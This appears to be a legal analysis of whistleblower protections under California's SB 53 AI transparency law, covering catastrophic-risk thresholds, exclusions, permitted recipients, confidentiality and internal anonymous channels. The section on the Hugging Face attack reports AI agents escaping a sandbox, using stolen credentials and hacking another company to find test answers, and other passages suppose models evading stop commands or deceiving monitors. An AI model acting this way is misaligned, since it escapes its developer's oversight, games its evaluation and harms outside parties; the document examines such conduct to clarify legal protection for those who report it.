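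An employee who notices a wrong number in a draft a week before publication may have no protection under section 1107.1 when she asks for a correction, although this is when the company could most easily make one. The section protects reports that the developer "has violated" the chapter, and an unpublished draft is probably not a violation. Section 1102.5 would help her if she refused to sign off on the draft, provided that publishing it would actually have been unlawful. It would also help if the company dismissed her because it expected her to report the error after publication.

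The card might instead give the correct 30 percent and describe the risk that remains after the company applies its safeguards as "low". The researcher may think that risk is high, but experts can disagree about such a label, so a court would probably treat her complaint as a difference of opinion. Her complaint would be stronger if she knew that the company's own assessment had rated the remaining risk as high, because the published label would then contradict the company's finding.

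## Reporting a danger when no law has been broken

Even if the company in the last example had published the correct figure and applied every safeguard its framework required, the researcher might still believe that the model could help someone kill thousands of people. In most industries she would have little protection if she said so. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 947 (Wilk)* (2022), an analysis of an unrelated California bill, private-sector whistleblower laws generally protect only workers who report unlawful conditions or activity.

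Section 1107.1 makes an exception for covered employees, who may report their company if they have reasonable cause to believe that its work creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of a catastrophic risk. The Legislature defined *catastrophic risk* in section 1107 but not the rest of the phrase.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss and damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

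### The risk and the model's part in it

The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the company's position could anticipate it, and a risk is material if it is large enough to affect a sensible decision. The Legislature set no minimum probability, so the 50-person threshold applies to the harm if it happens, not to the expected number of deaths, which would account for how likely the harm is.

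A one-in-a-hundred chance of an incident that kills 60 people could qualify if a court considers one in a hundred material, but a nine-in-ten chance of an incident that kills 40 people cannot, even though the average toll is 0.6 deaths in the first case and 36 in the second.

The risk can come from a model that the company never releases, because storage and internal use count. It can also come from a foundation model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, but probably not from a narrow system that only predicts protein shapes.

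The model does not have to be the only cause of the harm. Someone who gets instructions for a pathogen from a model still needs a laboratory, materials and some skill, but the model may have contributed materially if the person could not have succeeded without it. Correcting the person's spelling would not be a material contribution.

### Counting deaths and damage

The table applies the thresholds to invented cases in which the risk is foreseeable and material and the model's conduct is on the list.

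| Harm the employee foresees | Large enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One incident kills 49 people and seriously injures nobody else | No | The toll must exceed 50 |
| One incident kills 49 people and seriously injures two | Probably | Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, which makes 51 |
| Three separate incidents kill 30 people each | No | The total is 90, but no single incident exceeds 50 |
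| One incident kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property | No | Neither threshold is met, and nothing in the text allows adding them |
| One incident destroys $900 million of property and takes $300 million off share prices | No | Lost share value does not count, which leaves $900 million |

The Institute for Law & AI objects that California's law apparently doesn't protect an employee who reports a risk of 49 deaths to the government, even if a large developer is ignoring it. It calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's law covers significant harm to a single person.

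The exact number will matter less often than the example suggests. An event that kills 49 people usually injures many more, and forecasts of disasters are given as ranges. An engineer who thinks an attack could kill anywhere from 20 to 500 people may report it if the chance of more than 50 casualties is material. The threshold excludes her when something limits the number of possible casualties, such as when a model controls the machinery in a building where 30 people work.

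The single-incident rule is a bigger obstacle. The Institute gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. The act does not define "incident", so an employee could argue that a model that disables equipment in three hospitals on one night causes one incident. If the failures were months apart, the company would have the better argument. The company could also point out that the Legislature deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July text.

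An employee's lawyer might argue that the words "arising from a single incident" limit only property damage, because they come directly after the property threshold. But the list of model conduct depends on the same words, so it too would apply only to property damage. Any foreseeable risk of 51 deaths would then be a catastrophic risk whatever the model did, and a court would probably not accept that the Legislature meant this.

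Section 1107.2 excludes the loss of value of equity from "damage to or loss of property", a phrase the chapter uses only to define catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press took the section to mean that a whistleblower could not sue to recover a fall in the company's stock after her disclosure, but the exclusion does not address what an employee can recover from an employer who punishes her.

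The rule excludes only a fall in the value of a company's shares, including those of an attack's victim. A model that stole $1.1 billion of shares from brokerage accounts would still cause a loss of property. It is less certain whether lost business counts. An attack that closed a port for a week might cost shippers $2 billion in sales but break only $50 million of equipment. A company would argue that sales nobody has made yet are not property.

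### What the model must do

The incident must involve a foundation model that does one of these things:

- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
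- evades the control of its developer or user.

An engineer who fears that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen has to rely on the weapons category, the only one that plainly covers harm that a person plans and carries out. The act does not define "expert-level" help. The term most naturally means the kind of help a specialist could give, so a model that repeats a school textbook would not qualify.

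Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid would count if the model planned and ran it with nobody watching, but not if hackers used the model's help and decided each step themselves, even if the damage would reach $2 billion.

An attack is harder to classify when a criminal names the target, starts the model and leaves it to work for three days. The definition excludes attacks with meaningful "oversight, intervention, or supervision", and a criminal who only gives the first order arguably provides none of these. The Institute reads the definition as excluding any attack that a human directs, but the text does not mention direction. An employee who reported that a model could run the three-day attack alone would have a reasonable case, since the same ability would let it attack without any order.

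The list leaves out many accidents. Suppose a model that runs a chemical plant misreads a sensor and causes an explosion that kills 200 people. A human operator who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder or assault, and the model has not evaded anyone's control. The risk of that explosion is therefore not a catastrophic risk under the act. It would be one if the operators had tried to shut the model down and it had worked around them. Luskin asks whether the definition applies to human error or a design vulnerability. Either could lead to a catastrophic risk, but only if the model then does something on the list.

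The act does not define evading control, and it does not require a crime or any intention on the model's part. A model that ignores a stop command because of a programming fault might therefore qualify, but an employee still has to connect the evasion to a harm above the threshold.

### The exclusions

The first exclusion covers information that a model gives out if the same information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company can therefore defend itself by citing a library book or a website, but not a rival's chatbot.

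Much may depend on how "substantially similar form" is interpreted. The steps for making a toxin might be scattered across 40 scientific papers, while the model puts them in order and corrects the reader's mistakes. An employee could argue that the two forms are not substantially similar, and she would have stronger evidence if her team had compared people using the model with people using only a search engine. The exclusion does not help a company whose model would carry out an attack itself.

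The Legislature also excluded risks from lawful federal activity. Luskin objects that such activity can be deadly, citing the atomic tests in Nevada. The Public Press notes that the exclusion followed the Defense Department's July 2025 announcement of partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It concludes that employees would be unprotected if they warned that a federal agency might accidentally kill people with an AI system.

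That is probably right where the danger comes from the agency's own lawful use of a model. But the exclusion covers the government's activity, not everything a government supplier does. If a model escapes its developer's control during training, the risk comes from the developer's work, even if the Pentagon is a customer. An employee who reasonably believes that the agency is breaking the law can also argue that the exclusion does not apply.

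The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion adds almost nothing, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

### "Specific and substantial danger"

The act's wording resembles that of older laws. Federal law has long protected civil servants who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and New York's whistleblower law, which the Public Press quotes, uses almost the same words for employees in general. The California Legislature reversed the two adjectives, but nothing suggests that it intended a different meaning.

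Under those laws, the only test for a danger that breaks no rule is whether it is substantial and specific. A federal appeals court explained that test in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a 2010 case brought by the chief of the US Park Police. The court judged whether a danger was specific by how likely the harm was and how soon it might happen, and whether it was substantial by the consequences. It would not protect warnings of harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions. California courts don't have to follow that decision, but they would probably consider it if an employer raised it.

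The word "substantial" adds little in SB 53, because a risk that could kill 51 people is already substantial, but "specific" may add more. An employee who believes that AI systems will someday escape human control has a general fear. She describes a specific danger if she reports that a particular model got around a particular control last week and explains what it could do next. The danger must also come from the developer's own activities, so a warning about a rival's model would not qualify.

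The words "public health or safety" could matter most. Suppose a model could steal $2 billion from banks without human supervision. That is a catastrophic risk, because the definition lists theft and the loss exceeds $1 billion. But the company could argue that losing money does not endanger anyone's health or safety. The employee would answer that the Legislature set a property threshold and must have wanted people to report risks that meet it. The company could reply that the threshold still has a use, because it helps define critical safety incidents and therefore which employees are covered.

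None of the commentators discussed here raises this problem, and a court could decide it either way. An employee warning about property losses would be safer if she could show that they would also hurt people, for example because the attack would cut power to hospitals.

### Whether harm must have happened already

In December 2025 the Public Press reported that the act protects employees only if the safety problems they raise have already led to injury or death, or if they predict a disaster above the thresholds. Its table comparing SB 53 with other whistleblower laws goes further, listing employees as "Not protected" under SB 53 before harm occurs.

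The table is wrong, and it contradicts the article, which accepts that an employee may predict a catastrophe. Like the newspaper's criticism of Wiener's answer in November, the table treats the list of critical safety incidents as a list of what employees may report. In the Labor Code, that list only determines which employees are covered.

The bill's history helps explain the confusion. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the amendments had narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". A reader who mistook these categories for a list of reportable dangers would reach the newspaper's conclusion. Later in the analysis, the committee correctly describes the whistleblower clause as referring to a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

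The newspaper's complaint is fair for smaller harms. Suppose a safety engineer expects a model to escape its operators' control and kill three people, and no promise in the company's framework covers the case. Section 1107.1 does not protect her warning, because she has no breach to report and three deaths are far below the threshold. If the deaths then happen, the company has 15 days to report them to the state, and she has something to report under the section only if it fails to do so. The Institute similarly notes that the act does not protect people who warn of the risk of critical safety incidents, even through internal channels.

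### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined them to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without internet access. The models got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside, then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face in search of the answers to the test.

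The California Attorney General alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams.

On 10 August a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for requiring a company to file an incident report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Whether an employee could have reported a danger is a separate question, because it depends on what OpenAI's activities might have caused next as well as on the damage already done.

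If an OpenAI engineer who monitored the test environment had gone to the Attorney General soon after the attack, the engineer could easily have fit the models' conduct into the definition. The models had carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and had evaded their developer's control.

KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026) disagree in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The act excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and they argue that OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task, not an attack on a real company. Whichever reading is correct, the exclusion is part of the definition of a critical safety incident. The definition of catastrophic risk has no exception for evaluations, so an employee may report a danger found in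 a test.

The engineer could also have shown that another attack was foreseeable. Hugging Face had written on 16 July that the breach matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. The Attorney General later alleged that the breach was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". But these statements concern further hacking, and the engineer would have needed grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

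That would have been the hardest part of her case. Arnold and Llerena noted that the attack caused limited monetary harm and no physical injury, and they considered its connection to future events that might cause mass injury or damage "quite attenuated". They were asking whether OpenAI had to report the incident, which depends partly on whether it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. But the engineer would have faced much the same problem.

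She could have argued that agents able to find unknown flaws and use stolen credentials might enter a hospital's or a power company's network as easily as they entered Hugging Face's. The Attorney General makes a similar claim in his lawsuit, saying that OpenAI's actions could put critical infrastructure at risk, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI could have answered that the agents were looking for test answers and had no reason to touch a power grid.

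Her belief would probably have been reasonable if OpenAI had kept running similar tests in the same environment. She would have needed to show only that a reasonable engineer could see a material risk of a catastrophe, not that one was likely. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack for more than two days, and the company's monitoring had not stopped them. She could also have been specific by naming the models and the controls that had failed. If OpenAI had already stopped the tests and repaired the flaw, it would have been much harder to argue that its activities still posed the danger.

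A warning before the attack would have been more useful but harder to defend. The complaint alleges that for weeks beforehand OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources. An engineer who saw one of those signs would have known that the test environment leaked, but would have had little evidence that the leak could lead to mass casualties. She might have done better to look for a breach of the framework or some other law.

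Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may be right about the bill's safety duties, but its whistleblower clause would not have solved this problem, because it would have protected reports of a danger only if the danger involved mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage or something comparably grave.

California may change what companies have to report. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. If the Legislature adopted them, a company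 that hid an escape like this one could be breaking the act, and a covered employee could then report the breach without estimating how many people might die. CalMatters also mentions extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, but no change to the thresholds for reporting a danger.

### Whether the threshold will silence people

The Institute worries that the definition of catastrophic risk will have a chilling effect, because AI risks are new and it is extremely difficult to estimate exactly how much harm one could cause. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove that the risk would cause at least the required damage.

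Under section 1107.1, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so Rosenberg overstates what she must prove. She can be wrong and still be protected, for example if she estimates from good evidence that an attack could kill 200 people and a later analysis puts the maximum at 30. Despite its worry, the Institute calls the standard friendly to whistleblowers and thinks it encourages people to come forward before a risk turns into harm.

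The standard works against an employee who underestimates the danger. If she believes that at most 30 people could die and the true figure is 200, the company can argue that she never believed there was a catastrophic risk. The outcome is less clear for an employee who has made no estimate. She may know only that the model gives dangerous advice about pathogens, and a court would have to decide whether a belief that "many people could die" is enough. It probably would be for an infectious disease, where more than 50 deaths are easy to imagine, but the same belief would be less convincing for a break-in at a software company.

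The employee also has to decide whether to report before any court rules. Companies can hire experts to argue that the worst realistic outcome was below the threshold, and she will have less evidence to answer them if the danger she found is new. Even a lenient standard of belief may not reassure her, because she could lose her job and has to guess how a judge will view her forecast.

Ganz and Koch object to placing this burden on employees. They argue that until harm occurs, a developer need not report the specifics of a risk or act on one that is likely to cause harm. This is slightly too strong, since a large developer must follow its own framework, which may promise earlier action, and must send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. But if the framework makes no such promise about a newly discovered danger in a released model, an employee may be the only person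 able to tell the state about it.

One argument for a threshold is that the industry associations complained that "specific and substantial danger" was subjective, and a figure of 50 people at least makes clear to companies that ordinary disputes about product safety are outside the clause. The figure also keeps the clause close to the act's subject, catastrophe. However, it is difficult to apply before an event has happened, and employees will mostly be making predictions.

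Luskin notes that the federal Dodd-Frank Act sets no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation, and that the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act requires only good faith, not a minimum loss or a death. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* proposes a smaller change to the California clause, which would explicitly protect good-faith reports "even if risks later fall below thresholds". The clause already protects an employee who had reasonable cause for an estimate that proves too high. The proposal would add protection for an employee who honestly feared a catastrophe but had too little evidence to make that fear reasonable. It would not protect the engineer who correctly expected three deaths, because that harm is below the threshold.

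## Who may receive a report, and what the state does with it

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee's warning only if she gives it to the Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. If she goes to anyone else, she has to rely on section 1102.5, which has a longer list of recipients but protects only reports of lawbreaking.

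SB 53 does not require a whistleblower to raise the concern inside the company first, so an engineer who distrusts her managers can go straight to the state. The Institute for Law & AI considers this an advantage.

The table combines the two sections. The middle column applies only to covered employees, because nobody else is protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

| Recipient | Danger that breaks no law | Breach of the transparency chapter |
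|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| A federal agency | Protected | Protected |
| A member or committee of Congress | Uncertain | Protected for testimony to a hearing or inquiry; less certain for a private letter |
| OES, the Labor Commissioner or local police | Not protected | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| The employee's manager | Protected | Protected |
| A colleague with authority to investigate | Protected only if the colleague is also a covered employee | Protected |
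| A journalist or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

### Managers and colleagues

An employee's manager has authority over her, and so does anyone higher in the same chain of command. The board of directors controls the whole company, but a single outside director cannot normally give an engineer orders, so that director may not count as having authority over her.

Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports to a colleague outside her chain of command if that colleague has authority to investigate, discover or correct a breach. Section 1107.1 also requires the colleague to be a covered employee. Suppose an engineer tells one of the company's lawyers that a lawful release could help someone make a pathogen. If the lawyer decides which incidents the company must report to OES, he probably helps to manage the risk of such incidents, so the report counts under section 1107.1. If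 he handles employment disputes, the report probably does not count, even if the company has told staff to bring him their complaints.

The Institute favors the rule because it directs employees to the colleagues who can best assess a risk, which makes sense for a technical question. But the engineer may not know whether a colleague is a covered employee, and the company has no duty to publish a list, so she is safer telling her manager too.

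### Federal authorities and Congress

Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means the California or the US Attorney General. It almost certainly means California's, since the act also requires the Attorney General to report every year to the Legislature and the Governor. The ambiguity matters little in practice, because the act also protects reports to federal authorities, which include the US Attorney General.

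The act does not define "federal authority" or name any agency. The FBI would plainly qualify. Luskin and the Institute doubt whether members of Congress would.

An employee could argue that "authority" is a broader word than "agency", which section 1102.5 uses, and that courts must construe the act liberally. A congressional committee also has authority in the ordinary sense, because it can demand documents and summon witnesses. The company could reply that a single member of Congress has no such power. It could also point to the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which lists members and committees of Congress separately from federal agencies, as California's drafters could have done. A committee therefore more plausibly counts as a federal authority than a senator who receives a private letter, but a court could decide that neither does.

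This would matter for testimony like William Saunders's at a Senate hearing in 2024. If a covered employee testified today that her company had broken its safety framework, section 1102.5 would protect her, because it covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry. If she testified only that a lawful model was dangerous, her protection would depend on what "federal authority" means. She could send the Attorney General the same warning first, but the company could then say it had dismissed her for the testimony.

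The list also excludes officials of other states. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but section 1107.1 does not protect a covered employee who warns New York's attorney general about a danger that breaks no law.

### Why the Office of Emergency Services is missing

Developers must report critical safety incidents to OES, but section 1107.1 does not let employees report dangers there. The bill's history suggests that this gap is left over from an earlier version. In the July 2025 version, the Attorney General would have run the incident reporting system, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so companies and whistleblowers would have reported to the same office. By September the Legislature had moved incident reports to OES but had not added OES to the whistleblower list.

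The move came late. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the state administration said late amendments had kept OES's costs out of the bill's fiscal analysis. Another clause in the act lets either the Attorney General or OES pass on covered employees' reports, which suggests the drafters expected OES to receive some. This looks more like an oversight than a decision, though that is an inference from the order of events.

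Section 1102.5 fills part of the gap. OES is a government agency, so any employee may report a breach of law to it. But an employee who reports in the way the state seems to want could still be unprotected. Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that a model has been deceiving its monitors in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. On 10 March a safety engineer describes the incident on the OES website, which accepts reports from the public. The company has until 16 March to file its own report, so it has not yet broken that duty. Unless she reasonably believes it has broken some other law, neither section protects her. If she had given the same account to the Attorney General, she could have argued that it revealed a danger covered by section 1107.1.

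Her report might also get less attention at OES than the company's. The California Legislature required OES to review incident reports from developers but only allowed it to review those from the public.

### Journalists and the public

Neither section protects an employee who takes her warning to the press or posts it online. The Institute notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even in extreme circumstances, when the danger may be imminent. The list also leaves out nonprofits that advise insiders, such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Showing one of them a test result is not a protected disclosure under section 1107.1, even if the employee only wants advice on where to send it.

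In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Section 1107.1 does not cover statements to the public. If Anthropic had dismissed him for saying the same thing while he was still employed, he could not have relied on either section.

Sending his warning to the Attorney General would not have been enough, because it expressed only a general fear about AI. To report a specific danger, he would have needed to identify something Anthropic was doing and explain how it could lead to a catastrophe. Losing his unvested equity was also not retaliation in itself, because he had not yet earned it, whereas OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened equity that staff already owned.

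Lawmakers have reasons to prefer that employees report to officials rather than journalists. An official can check a claim before anyone acts on it, and a public account of how a model helps with a pathogen might help somebody make one. Companies also worry about their trade secrets. But an employee who reports to an official and gets no answer has no other protected route under SB 53. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects public disclosure in limited cases, including when the authorities have not taken appropriate action in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The Right to Warn letter had similarly asked companies to promise not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

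### From the hotline to the Governor

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General through a hotline that already serves workers in every industry. A workplace notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations gives the number as 1-800-952-5225. She can also write to the Attorney General, since section 1107.1 protects the information she gives by any route.

The hotline's statute (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1102.7*) describes it as a line for reporting possible violations of statutes, rules and regulations, and breaches of a company's duties to its shareholders, investors or employees. SB 53 also opens it to warnings about dangers that break no law, which the person answering the phone may not expect.

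The Attorney General must refer each call to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation". If the caller alleges a breach of the transparency chapter, the obvious authority is the Attorney General's own office, because only the Attorney General may sue for the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the caller describes a danger that breaks no law, the appropriate authority is unclear. The statute sets no deadline for the referral and does not require anyone to investigate or to tell the caller the outcome. A large developer, by contrast, must send monthly updates to an employee who uses its anonymous internal channel.

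Under SB 53, the Attorney General may also send a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The Attorney General must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but can still decide to send a report that contains trade secrets. SB 1047 would have gone further by expressly allowing officials to publish complaints.

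### How confidential a report is

Section 1102.7 requires the Attorney General, or the agency that receives the referral, to keep what a hotline caller discloses, including her identity and her employer's, confidential during the "initial review" of the call. The Institute's statement that the outside channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality is therefore not quite right for the hotline.

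The Institute's complaint still has merit because the protection is brief and narrow. The statute does not define "initial review", which might end as soon as an agency decides that a report deserves a full investigation. The company is likely to learn of the report around then and wonder who made it. Section 1102.7 also refers only to calls and information received through the hotline, so a letter to the Attorney General seems to fall outside it.

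After the initial review, SB 53 protects a covered employee's identity unevenly. The Attorney General must leave out of the yearly report anything that would compromise her confidentiality, but the act does not list her confidentiality among the risks to consider before passing on an individual report. Her name could therefore reach a federal agency that buys models from her employer. A careful official would remove the name, but the act does not require it.

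She can avoid some of this by not giving her name, which section 1102.7 doesn't require. But investigators could not ask her questions, and if the company dismissed her, she would have to prove that she was the caller.

SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from disclosure under California's Public Records Act. The Legislature's stated reason was that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption also keeps a company from using a records request to find out who complained.

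SB 53's public records exemption lets the state withhold a report but does not forbid releasing it. The exemption applies only to California's records law, so the federal Freedom of Information Act and its exemptions govern any copy sent to a federal agency. SB 53's exemption also does not cover an accountant who reports a breach under section 1102.5, because she is not a covered employee. She would have to rely on California's older exemption for complaints to the Attorney General.

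### The yearly report

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. Since there is no earlier report, the first one should cover everything since SB 53 took effect. OES must produce a similar report on critical safety incidents.

Anonymity will be hard to preserve because the act probably binds only about five developers, with fairly small safety teams. Even a summary as brief as "one report about a model evading its monitors" might let a company identify the employee who made the report. The Attorney General may therefore have to publish little more than the total number of reports.

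The total will also exclude warnings to managers or federal agencies, and reports of breaches made by employees the law does not cover. On its own, a low number could mean that the companies are behaving well, that problems get fixed internally, or that people are afraid to report.

### What the two offices had built by late 2026

The Governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, to implement SB 53. It proposed two positions and $618,000 for OES to set up its reporting systems. In March 2026 Senate budget staff recommended leaving both proposals open, so these figures are the administration's requests and don't show how many people it hired.

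Even with all eight positions, the Department of Justice would have a small team. The budget gave the whole department 6,093 positions, and those eight employees would presumably have to enforce the rest of the act as well as handle whistleblowers' reports. A single detailed warning about a model's ability to design pathogens could occupy several specialists for weeks.

When Mondaq published its compliance guide, OES had not yet released a system for incident reports and was relying on contact details on its website. It has since opened an online portal where developers and the public can confidentially submit incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The page does not list covered employees' reports among those the portal accepts, and it gives no count of the reports OES has received.

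The Legislature did not order the Attorney General to build anything comparable, and left whistleblowers with the existing hotline. Rob Bonta, the Attorney General, was adding AI expertise for other reasons too. *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that he told Reuters earlier in 2026 about a program for AI oversight, accountability and regulation. In that interview he discussed chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors or give them instructions for suicide, and sexualized images made by xAI's Grok. Lawyers who know those cases may not be able to judge whether a model can escape its developer's control.

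Catastrophic risk became a higher priority for Bonta's office after the attack on Hugging Face. At a conference on 30 September 2026, Bonta said that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and called the work "a top priority" and "all hands on deck", according to Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*. His lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the office can act on a major incident, but not how it would handle a single employee's warning about something that has not happened yet.

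In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how to sort and prioritize information about AI incidents among the design choices that would shape California's system for years. Michael Chen, a co-author, now works at OES, so the office has at least one person who has studied the problem.

### A danger that breaks no law

The state's options are weakest for the kind of report that SB 53 newly protects. The Institute argues that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, that OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Even if an engineer followed the statute and was right about a model's danger, the company could still release it.

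The Attorney General could still pass the engineer's warning to the Governor or the Legislature, who can change the law, or to a federal agency with specialists. The office could also look for a breach that the engineer had missed. A large developer must follow its own framework, so a warning about a release that looks lawful might lead investigators to discover that the developer skipped a test it had promised. The developer might also fix the problem once it learned that the state was asking questions.

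The suit against OpenAI relies partly on public nuisance law, which suggests a more forceful route. In California, an activity that harms or endangers the health of a whole community can be a public nuisance even if no statute mentions it. If courts accept that theory for dangerous AI systems, the Attorney General could ask a judge to stop a serious danger that the transparency chapter doesn't prohibit.

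The same ruling would help employees outside the safety team. California's Penal Code makes a public nuisance a crime, so an employee who reasonably believed her company's model was a public nuisance would be reporting a violation of law. Section 1102.5 would then protect her regardless of her job, and she could take the report to OES.

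## The anonymous internal channel at large developers

Section 1107.1(e) requires a large frontier developer to run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can make anonymous reports. The developer must update the reporter every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. By contrast, someone who calls the Attorney General's hotline may never learn what became of their report.

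### What the company must provide

Only large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The July 2025 version of the bill covered every developer, so summaries that apply the requirement to all frontier developers do not describe the enacted law. A startup with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue cannot punish people who report, but it does not have to give them an anonymous way to do so. If its revenue passes the threshold, it gets no extra time to set up the channel.

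The company must open the channel to covered employees and may open it to others. The Institute for Law & AI thinks section 1102.5 protects any employee who uses the channel to report a violation of law, because the people who run it must have authority to investigate. Companies might not let every employee use it, though. SB 1047 would also have required them to admit contractors' staff, but SB 53 does not.

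A covered employee may use the channel to report the same breaches and dangers that she may report to the Attorney General, but she needs only to believe "in good faith" that her information points to one of them. For example, an engineer who has seen no documents might hear from a colleague who tends to exaggerate that executives overruled the biosecurity team before a release. If she honestly believes the story, she may use the channel, although the story might not give her the reasonable cause she needs to go to the Attorney General. The lower standard suits an internal process, since a mistaken report only requires some checking by the company and no outsider hears of it.

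Each monthly update must cover the status of the company's investigation and the actions it has taken in response to the disclosure. The statute does not require reasons, a deadline or an outcome, so a company may be able to lawfully report "still under review" for several months in a row.

The quarterly duty applies to "the disclosures and responses", which suggests that officers and directors must see the substance of each report. Giving them only the number of reports would probably not be enough. If a covered employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share that report with the accused person. No express rule forbids sharing it, though a company that did so would have trouble calling its process reasonable.

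Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 sets no period for which the company must keep the records.

### How a company answers someone it cannot name

A one-way web form or a suggestion box would not satisfy the act, because the company could receive a report but never reply. Companies solve the problem with a two-way message system, which typically works like this:

1. The employee opens a website that an outside provider hosts, preferably on her own phone and not on a work laptop.
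2. She writes her report, and the site gives her a case number and a password.
3. The provider passes the text to the company's investigators without her name or any trace of her device.
4. The investigators post their questions and monthly updates in the case file.
5. She logs in with the number and password, reads the messages and answers if she wants to.

OpenAI has run a system of this kind, the Integrity Line, since April 2024. It takes spoken and written reports. In its current Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) states that it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and that it sends any follow-up questions through the line.

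If the employee never logs in again, a message waiting in the case file probably still counts as an update, since the company has no other way to reach her.

### One report, from submission to the board

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that a monitoring system will check every session in which its coding model works alone. On 3 February, an engineer who maintains the system discovers that it has skipped half of those sessions since December. The company plans to release a more capable version of the model on 24 February. Her manager approved the change that caused the gap, so she uses the anonymous channel.

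An anonymous report may still identify the employee who wrote it. If only six people can open the monitoring logs and she attaches an extract, the company can narrow the source to those six. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel. The problem would be worst at a company with hardly any safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If that is right, a report from a covered employee there could have come from only a few people.

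An employee who reports anonymously can leave out the details that could identify her, but then the investigators might have nothing to check. OpenAI warns in its policy that it may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague.

The act does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously. An investigator has a legitimate reason to ask who first noticed the problem, because that person knows the most about it. The company might also check who opened the relevant logs that week, which it could do even if the reporting system hid the employee's device. She could argue that a process is not anonymous, or not reasonable, if the company identifies the people who use it. A court might well agree, but she would have to sue to find out.

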